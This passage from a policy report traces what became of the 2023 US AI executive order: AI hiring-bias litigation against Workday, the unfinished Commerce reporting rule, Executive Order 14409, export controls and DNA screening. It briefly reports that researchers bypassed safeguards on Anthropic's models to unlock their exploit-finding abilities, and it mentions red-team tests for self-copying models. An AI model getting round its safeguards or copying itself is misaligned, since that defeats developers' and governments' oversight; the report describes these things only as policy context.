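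But the office's opinion does not bind judges. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can change what private plaintiffs may claim under it. An applicant can still sue over the gap between the 60 and the 40, and the company's lawyers can cite the opinion in reply. Intentional discrimination is also still banned, so a company that picked the screen because it rejected one group would be liable under either view of the law.

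For applicants, losing the EEOC as an investigator probably matters more than losing its guidance. A rejected applicant knows only their own result, not that the screen passed, for example, 60 people from one group and 40 from another. The EEOC can demand those figures from an employer while it investigates a charge. If it closes the charge, the applicant has to find a lawyer, file a suit and persuade a judge to order the company to release its records. The workforce reports that the EEOC wants to end would be a weaker substitute because they show who works at a company, not who applied.

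Employers also lost guidance they could use. A former management lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the groups that criticized the removals, told Law360 that companies look to informal federal guidance when courts have not yet dealt with a new technology. David Walton, who advises employers at the law firm Fisher Phillips, said employers' legal duties had not changed and told Law360 that companies "should be developing guardrails on their own".

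### Mobley v. Workday

Private plaintiffs are testing these arguments in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that employers rejected him every time, often within minutes. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools evaluate only qualifications.

The court first had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable at all, since employers make the hiring decisions. In April 2024 the EEOC urged the court to treat Workday as an employment agency, which Title VII covers, and cited its own AI guidance, according to Bloomberg Government. The court rejected that theory but found that Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows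 Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In July 2024 the judge let the disparate-impact claims continue and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims.

On 16 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily approved an age-discrimination collective action, a group case that people must choose to join. The ruling came three weeks after Trump's order against disparate-impact liability and shows that the order could do little to affect a private suit already in court.

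Workday argued that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Rita Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026 and found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation of the law persuasive, according to HR Dive (2026). That interpretation was not one of the deleted AI documents, but the ruling illustrates what plaintiffs may lose when an agency withdraws its reading of a statute. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling before the case was over, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported.

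The plaintiffs had more trouble getting evidence. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Workday can therefore assure customers that it tests its products rigorously while keeping the results from people who say the products harmed them. The agencies' advice to audit hiring software would not have solved this problem, since a company can run its audits through its lawyers.

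Lin allowed more claims to go forward on 22 June 2026. One was that Workday's software flags applicants for signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. She also held that Workday might be liable under California law to applicants in other states, because it allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported that claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remained in the case. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

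Workday now wants to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two court filings the company made on 10 November 2026. In one, Workday opposed nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability that it said could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

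Workday's best argument is that the applicants did not all face the same practice. The plaintiffs challenge three features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications fit, or find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. To belong to the age collective, a person must show that the features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of people who joined. An applicant whose résumé went straight to a human recruiter would have no claim about AI, even if the rejection was unfair.

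Workday also points out that applicants report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications fail and plaintiffs could easily collect rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software lowered their chances. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the features on and off. The plaintiffs have not produced such a comparison either. Workday says their expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

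Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants could still sue individually, but few can afford to hire a statistician for a case about one job.

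## The reporting rule for large AI models that was never finished

The 2023 order's most contested requirement was that developers of very large AI models report to the government. When Biden left office, the Commerce Department had only proposed a rule to make that requirement permanent, so it had less to undo than agencies that wanted to drop their guidance on discrimination, which they had to take down or rescind. Commerce has not issued a final rule since.

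### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Commerce Department began with a survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in the 2023 order. BIS runs export controls and studies the industries that supply the military. It required answers from companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. By September, BIS had collected initial responses from major developers and providers of computing power, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

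The 2023 order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. BIS therefore proposed a permanent reporting duty in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, under the tracking number RIN 0694-AJ55. The public had until 11 October to comment.

The reporting requirement would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. BIS defined "company" to include universities and research centers. A foreign company training a model abroad would not have had to report.

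Anyone covered would have had to email BIS if they were carrying out a very large training run or acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within the next six months. The emails would have been due every quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October.

The first email would only have to identify the activity. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an unfinished filing and seven days to answer follow-up questions, though it could ask for more time on those. A company that stopped all reportable activity would still have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

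BIS planned to ask about training plans, security, model weights and red-team tests, the subjects named in the 2023 order. On the tests, it wanted to know whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, use software tools to influence real or virtual events, or make it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons. BIS could also have asked about anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security, so a company could not have known from the rule alone exactly what it would have to disclose.

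The proposal gave BIS no power to stop a training run or delay a release. The Defense Production Act also bars BIS from disclosing companies' answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. This partly addresses Representative Mace's worry about handing over companies' most valuable secrets, but a legal ban on disclosure does not prevent hackers from stealing them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

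The paperwork would have been light for companies of this size. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the survey. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

### How large a model or cluster had to be

The proposed rule covered training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, meaning basic calculations such as one addition or one multiplication. Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which BIS counted as two operations. The 2023 order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

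A cluster would have counted if it could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second and its machines were connected by links faster than 300 gigabits a second. BIS raised the link speed from the 100 gigabits set in the 2023 order, which would have excluded some clusters with slower networks.

Suppose each AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold is then:

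10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5, or 100,000 chips

Chips never reach their theoretical maximum for long during training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If the cluster runs at 40% of its maximum, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The time it needs to reach the training threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

A company with such a cluster could therefore start and finish a reportable training run between two quarterly emails, which helps explain why BIS also wanted to know about companies' plans.

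A company with far fewer than 100,000 chips could still have to report a model. With 20,000 chips, it would be well below the cluster threshold but could reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. Conversely, a cloud provider that rented out a cluster above the threshold for many small jobs would have to report the cluster, even if no customer trained a large model on it.

Chips work faster when they use less precise numbers, but BIS did not specify which precision to assume for its cluster threshold. This could have mattered for Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the cluster would have been just under the threshold at that precision and at almost twice the threshold at 8-bit precision. xAI soon expanded Colossus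 enough to exceed the threshold at either precision.

BIS also defined a "training run" as any process by which a model learns from data, including the tuning that follows the main training. It did not say whether a developer had to add together the operations used in each stage. If the main training used 7 × 10^25 operations and the tuning used 5 × 10^25, the model would have passed the threshold only if the two were added together.

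In September 2024, BIS believed that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the training threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI passed it with Grok 3, which was released in February 2025 and took several times 10^26 operations to train. The leading models of late 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, have very probably passed it too. Developers rarely publish the figures, so outsiders have to estimate them from what they know about chips and training times. The reporting rule would have given the government a list of such models and clusters without the need for these estimates.

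Commerce could have raised the thresholds over time to exempt smaller developers from reporting, but this would also have exempted models as capable as those the original thresholds covered.

### What commenters wanted changed

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the nation's largest business lobby, argued in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that BIS had not justified quarterly reporting, and it recommended annual reports instead. Annual reports would have taken companies less time. But at the speed worked out above, a developer could train, test and release a model between one report and the next. To give the government the same warning, annual reports would have had to cover plans at least a year ahead, and few companies in this industry can say reliably what they will be training in twelve months.

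In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, since a developer with better data or methods can build a more capable model with fewer operations. But a company can calculate how much it will use before training begins. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists, so a rule based only on test results could not have required advance notice.

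The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* a voluntary channel for company employees and third parties to send reports to BIS, and a larger role for outside evaluators and civil society groups. This would have addressed a weakness in the proposal. BIS would have depended on each company's account of its own tests, and an employee who thought that account was misleading had no special way to tell BIS.

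### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act for its legal authority. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to carry out the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. President Obama had delegated this power to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 in 2012.

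BIS's case for the rule started with the military's use of AI. Makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, and BIS expected them to need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models and whether it should encourage more of them. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for equipment where a mistake could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

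The tests of dangerous abilities had a looser connection to defense suppliers. BIS argued that enemies and terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, and that the government needed the test results to decide whether defense companies should invest in countermeasures.

Republican critics of the 2023 order replied that Congress had written the Act to secure production. Typically, the government asks factories how much they can make of something the military is short of. Under the proposal, BIS would have asked a company with no military customers whether its chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon. The critics saw this as supervision of a new technology, which they thought Congress should authorize separately.

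The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the proposal gave them some support. The bureau described the information as vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". That wording sounds more like a product-safety regulation than a study of how much American industry can produce.

The objection that the Act should not apply in peacetime is weak, because the passages BIS relied on do not require a war or an emergency. BIS regularly surveys industries about employment, supply chains, research and finances for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. Congress also defined "national defense" in the Act to include homeland security and "any directly related activity", which helps connect the term to terrorism and cyberattacks.

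The critics had a better argument about the proposal's scope. The reporting duty had no end date, unlike an ordinary industry study, which ends when officials have their answers. It also covered plans for products that did not yet exist and let BIS add questions about almost any risk to national security. A judge might have accepted questions about computing clusters and the protection of model weights, since they resemble the usual questions about factories and suppliers. The same judge might have doubted that a model's ability to copy itself was part of the same subject.

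Courts would also have been less likely to accept Commerce's reading of the Act than in earlier decades, because the Supreme Court had told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024) to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The phrase "in his discretion" would still have given Commerce a good argument that Congress had left the choice to the president. But BIS never issued a final rule for a company to challenge, so no court had to decide whether the Act allowed one.

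### What became of the proposal

Federal agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda, which the government publishes twice a year. In the fall 2024 edition, Commerce placed the reporting rule at the "final rule stage", meaning that BIS was working to turn the proposal into a binding rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

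The rule was still at that stage in the spring 2025 edition, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) described in September, more than seven months after Trump revoked the order the rule was meant to carry out. The entry probably remained because nobody had removed it. Trump had campaigned against the 2023 order, so his administration is unlikely to have planned to complete the order's most contested requirement, and it gave no other sign of doing so.

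The rule does not appear in two later accounts of Commerce's plans. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three main projects for BIS, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the department's pending, completed and withdrawn rules. Neither omission proves much, since the first document covers only the most important projects and the second only rules that affect international trade.

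No final rule or formal notice of withdrawal is known for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). In February 2026, a website that tracks federal regulations still listed it as a proposed rule with no matching final rule. Companies have no duty to report under the proposal, whether or not it was formally withdrawn.

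Commerce could not easily resume work on the proposal. Its thresholds date from 2023 and the public comments from 2024, and it relies partly on a revoked order for its authority. But BIS also cited the Defense Production Act and Obama's 2012 delegation, and the revocation order left both in place. Commerce's statement of priorities still describes surveys of the industrial base as part of BIS's work. A future secretary could probably send developers another survey like the January 2024 one without a new executive order, though critics would raise the same objections to it.

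The public does not know whether any company kept reporting after January 2025. Neither the survey nor the rule required it, because the survey had asked for only one set of answers and the rule, which would have required regular updates, never took effect. Companies could still have sent updates voluntarily, and because the law keeps such answers confidential, the lack of public reports does not show that they stopped.

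### State disclosure laws

California and New York adopted their own disclosure laws in 2025. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

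These laws give the public more information than the federal proposal would have, since BIS could not have published companies' answers. But they provide less warning, because neither state requires companies to announce a training run six months ahead or to register a large computing cluster. Reports on incidents and internal risks also go to state officials rather than to the federal agencies responsible for national security.

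### Executive Order 14409

Trump returned to federal access to information about advanced models on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. He asked for a system that differs from the 2024 proposal in almost every respect. According to the White House text, it is voluntary, concentrates on cyberattacks, and lets the government examine the model itself.

In section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The same agencies also had to design a framework for developers to request this decision while still developing a model.

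A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. It can also work with the government to choose those partners. The aim is for hospitals, banks and utilities to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before criminals get a similar tool. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still meet the order's terms.

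Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection because it restricts only what officials can do under section 3, and the order elsewhere leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. It also does not mention reporting. The 2024 proposal would have required companies to give the government information but not to get its permission, so section 3(c) would not by itself prevent Commerce from reviving it.

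The agencies finished the framework close to their deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it. The official did not tell the public what the framework contained, including how long the government would normally have a model or what would happen if it found a serious problem. Companies invited to the meeting could presumably learn these terms.

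### The export directive to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement on 12 June 2026 in an "is-informed letter", which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license for exports that other companies may be free to make.

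The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to a warning from another American company. According to the public reporting it cites, the company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

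On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but his letter did not cover Fable 5. The same day, another developer announced that it had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. Commerce later reversed the Anthropic directive completely, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026).

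Lutnick based the letter on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on regulations about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found this use of the law novel. Commerce had long held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export, and had published three opinions to that effect between 2009 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

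The 2024 proposal looks modest compared with Lutnick's letter. Its legal basis was open to dispute, but the Defense Production Act at least included a power to require reports. The proposal would also have applied to every developer above a published threshold, while the letter bound a single company. The letter also took two products away from users worldwide until the company or the government found another solution.

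The reporting rule might not have prevented this. Anthropic would have had to describe its red-team tests and safeguards, but it could not have reported a bypass it did not know about. The rule might have helped afterward, because officials would already have had the company's test results and a list of comparable models to help them judge how serious the warning was and whether other developers had the same problem.

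### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk. Each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and form a board committee to study the auditors' findings, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) added that the standards include protections against AI systems gaining unintended access.

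Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He planned to appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. The signers left open the possibility of turning the steps into "laws and regulations" over time, and Amodei said that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

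Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have described their own tests, and no one would have checked their answers. Outside auditors could improve on that, but they report to a committee of the company's directors. None of the three steps that Rugaber and colleagues described requires the company to give the findings to the government. Trump's committee might ask for them, but a company that refused would be breaking a moral commitment rather than a law.

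### What the government would learn, and when

The table compares the 2024 proposal with the system under Executive Order 14409.

| Subject | 2024 proposal | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Compulsory, once final | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Any trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those the NSA finds to have advanced cyber capabilities |
| How a company knows it is covered | It compares its own figures with a published threshold | It asks the government, which uses a classified benchmark |
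| Computing clusters | Owners report those above 10^20 operations a second | No reports |
| Evidence about the model | The company's answers and test results | Direct access to the model |
| Biological weapons and self-copying | Part of the red-team results BIS wanted | No part in deciding which models are covered |
| Model kept for internal use | Reported because of its training | Access depends on a plan to release it to partners |

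Suppose a company decides in March to train a new model throughout September. It will test the model in October and November, give it to trusted partners on 1 December, and release it to the public in January.

Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have heard about the training run by 15 April. If it sent its questions on 1 May, the company would have had to answer by 31 May. The government would then have known about the training plans and the security measures protecting them three months before training began. It could have used that time, for example, to warn the company about a foreign intelligence service trying to steal the weights.

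The test results would have come much later. BIS could have asked for them after the company's October email, and the answers might have arrived around the end of November, covering only the tests finished by then. The next email would have been due on 15 January. BIS suggested in its explanation of the rule that companies would keep updating their earlier answers, but under the regulation's wording, a company with no other large run under way or planned needed only to confirm that fact. The public might therefore have been using the model before the government received the last results, if it received them at all.

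Under Executive Order 14409, the company could wait until autumn before telling the government anything. If it took part and the NSA designated the model, officials could start using the model as early as 1 November, a month before the partners. They could run their own attacks on it, which would give them much better evidence of what it can do than the company's description. They would have little time to act on the results, and the order would give them no power to make the company wait.

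The 2026 system therefore works best when a cooperative company is about to release a model that is dangerous mainly because of its hacking abilities. The 2024 proposal would have been more useful if a company preferred not to talk to the government or never meant to release its model. If the company in the example decided in October to keep the new model for its own researchers, BIS would already have known about it for six months under the 2024 proposal, while the agencies working under Trump's order might never learn that it existed.

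## What happened to work on standards, biosecurity, patents and cloud services

Commerce never finished the reporting rule, but agencies had completed much of their other work under the 2023 order by the time Trump revoked it. What happened to each item in this table depended mostly on who still wanted it and what legal authority it had.

| Item | Where it stood in late 2026 | What mainly decided the outcome |
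|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | No withdrawal known | NIST needs no executive order to write voluntary guidance |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Under revision in August | A statute keeps it alive, and a White House plan ordered cuts |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed in June 2025 | The Commerce Department's own interest in testing |
| Framework for screening synthetic DNA | Replaced by a stricter policy on 5 November | A separate order, with support from industry and both parties |
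| Guidance on AI-assisted inventions | Replaced in November 2025 | The Patent Office's own interest, within limits set by statute |
| Homeland Security advisory board | No members since January 2025 | A decision covering all the department's advisory committees |
| Rule on foreign cloud customers | No final rule known | Commerce's inaction, although an older order still supports part of it |

### Standards and testing at NIST

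NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, before the 2023 order, according to AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. More than 240 organizations helped develop it over 18 months, according to NIST's page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The revocation did not affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework of this kind and update it periodically.

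The 2023 order led to a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST published this Generative AI Profile in July 2024, according to RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026). It covers twelve risks, including confidently stated false answers, leaks of private data and help with making weapons, and suggests how organizations could address each.

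The profile is not known to have been withdrawn, and it has gained some legal weight since the revocation. In June 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed an AI law that can protect a company from liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the profile or another recognized framework.

The older framework, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), faces more change than the profile. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change, according to a note at the top of its online text. NIST had not finished the revision in August 2026. In July 2026, the online text still included NIST's 2023 instruction that organizations prioritize "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in the workforce that manages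 AI risks.

How much this matters depends on how NIST edits such passages. In one, NIST advises organizations to draw on people from different disciplines and demographic groups, with different experience and expertise. It could delete a few words and still tell a hospital to consult doctors as well as engineers before buying diagnostic software, or it could cut the whole passage. NIST must also decide whether advice on harmful bias counts as a reference to DEI. The White House did not tell it to remove references to bias, which the framework treats as a basic problem of trustworthy AI.

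The instruction covers only the framework, although the profile also discusses misinformation and AI's environmental impact. If NIST revises only the framework, a company that uses both documents will find advice on misinformation in the profile but not in the framework. Both are voluntary, so a company can also keep using the 2023 version of the framework.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He kept it at NIST as the main government contact for developers who want to test their models voluntarily, and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. No statute required him to keep the institute, but its testing was still useful to the department.

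### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

The framework for screening DNA orders ended up stricter under Trump than it had been under Biden. Suppliers that screen orders compare the sequence of the ordered gene with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, as the 2023 order had directed.

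The funding condition the order called for applied to synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness. The government relied mainly on suppliers' statements that they complied. It planned to widen the screening on 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Suppliers would then also screen for sequences known to make an organism more harmful, even if they did not come from a pathogen or toxin that the government already regulated.

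On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. He gave officials 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the gene synthesis screening framework. He also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed that request in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), because the government needed legislation to cover laboratories without federal funding.

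The White House issued the revised DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The revision was 15 months late, and the date for widening the old framework had already passed.

Under the new policy, a supplier's own statement that it complies is no longer enough. NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening services, including by trying to get past them. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) through a service that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders to the federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The health and agriculture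 departments will maintain a public list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

The policy also tightens the rules for benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. A new machine must block any job that a verified service has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole university. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

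If a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a gene 900 nucleotides long, it will have to use a supplier on the public list, which will screen the sequence and check that the laboratory is real. A start-up with only private investors can order the same gene from a supplier that serves no federally funded customers. Nobody has to check that order, so the policy leaves out the buyers the government is likely to know least about.

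Trump had criticized much of the 2023 order as a burden on innovation, but DNA screening had unusually broad support. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Hopkins attributed its momentum to security concerns in both parties, industry support and several biosecurity incidents. According to the conservative American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), many suppliers already screen voluntarily and want a legal requirement. Screening adds costs that less careful competitors avoid, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage.

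Such a rule could also protect established suppliers from new ones, the kind of regulatory capture that Ted Cruz had warned about in AI. Hopkins listed this among the risks of screening policy. The risk seems smaller here than in many industries because several screening tools are free and open-source, as AEI noted. But a new supplier would still have to pay to verify customers and keep years of records.

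In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also called for a legal requirement in an open letter, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The paper comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter. Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies signed it too. DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost of such a law, so their signatures are stronger evidence of industry support than those of the AI companies.

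Scientists welcomed the November policy but pointed to its gaps. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science* magazine, 王 (2026) quoted Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as saying that the policy would make misuse harder. Esvelt was concerned that someone could avoid screening by splitting an order into pieces below the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. People can also alter a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch.

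Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. If the agency is slow to verify screening services, laboratories may have few approved suppliers when the requirements begin.

No statute requires the policy, so a later president could weaken it as easily as Trump replaced the framework. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would put screening into law. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is.

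### Who counts as an inventor

The Patent Office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions but could not change the law that the guidance explains. In 2020 it refused to accept an AI system called DABUS as the inventor on two patent applications. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor under the Patent Act. The court did not rule on inventions that a person makes with an AI system's help.

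USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) addressed that question on 13 February 2024, two weeks before the 2023 order's deadline. A person could be the inventor if they had made a "significant contribution" to the invention. The office took three factors for judging this from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about when several people share credit for an invention. Each person must contribute significantly to the idea (or, in some cases, to making it work), contribute something substantial compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what experts already know.

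John Squires, the new director of the USPTO, rescinded all of this guidance on 28 November 2025. In *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), he argued that the *Pannu* factors only help to divide credit between people. Because an AI system is not a person, they do not apply when one person invents with its help. Squires compared AI to laboratory equipment and returned to the ordinary test of conception, under which an inventor must have formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

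The two approaches differ most for a person working alone. In one of the office's 2024 examples, described by the intellectual property blog IPKat in *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024), Ruth and Morgan run a business that sells remote-control cars. Suppose instead that Ruth works alone and asks a free AI system for an original transaxle, the part that combines the gears and the axle. It gives her a schematic and a description, and she thinks the design should work.

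Ruth is not the inventor of the unchanged design under the 2024 guidance, because she only recognized a general problem and passed it to the AI system. Building the part exactly as drawn would not help her case. She would probably also fail under the 2025 guidance, because Squires wrote that "a general goal or research plan" is not enough. But he did not say whether someone can conceive an invention by reading and understanding a finished design, so Ruth could argue that she did.

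Now suppose the part jams when she builds it, and she experiments until she finds a version that works. Under the 2024 guidance she is an inventor because her changes are a significant contribution, even though the AI system supplied the starting point. Under the 2025 guidance she must have a definite idea of the entire working part. She probably has one by the end of her experiments, and Squires allowed inventors to use ideas from other sources. However, if her patent also claims a gear arrangement that she took unchanged from the AI system, the 2025 wording is arguably less favorable to her, because a significant contribution to the whole is no longer the test.

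Most commentators nonetheless expected the new guidance to help applicants. Rich and Borella (2025) described the change as a "point of emphasis" rather than a new rule, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. They thought Squires wanted examiners to be more flexible. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *USPTO issues superseding guidance on inventorship for AI-assisted inventions*, went further, suggesting that directing an AI system, or selecting or interpreting its output, may qualify a person as an inventor if they contribute meaningfully to the idea. This reading is optimistic, because the 2025 guidance lists none of those activities as sufficient.

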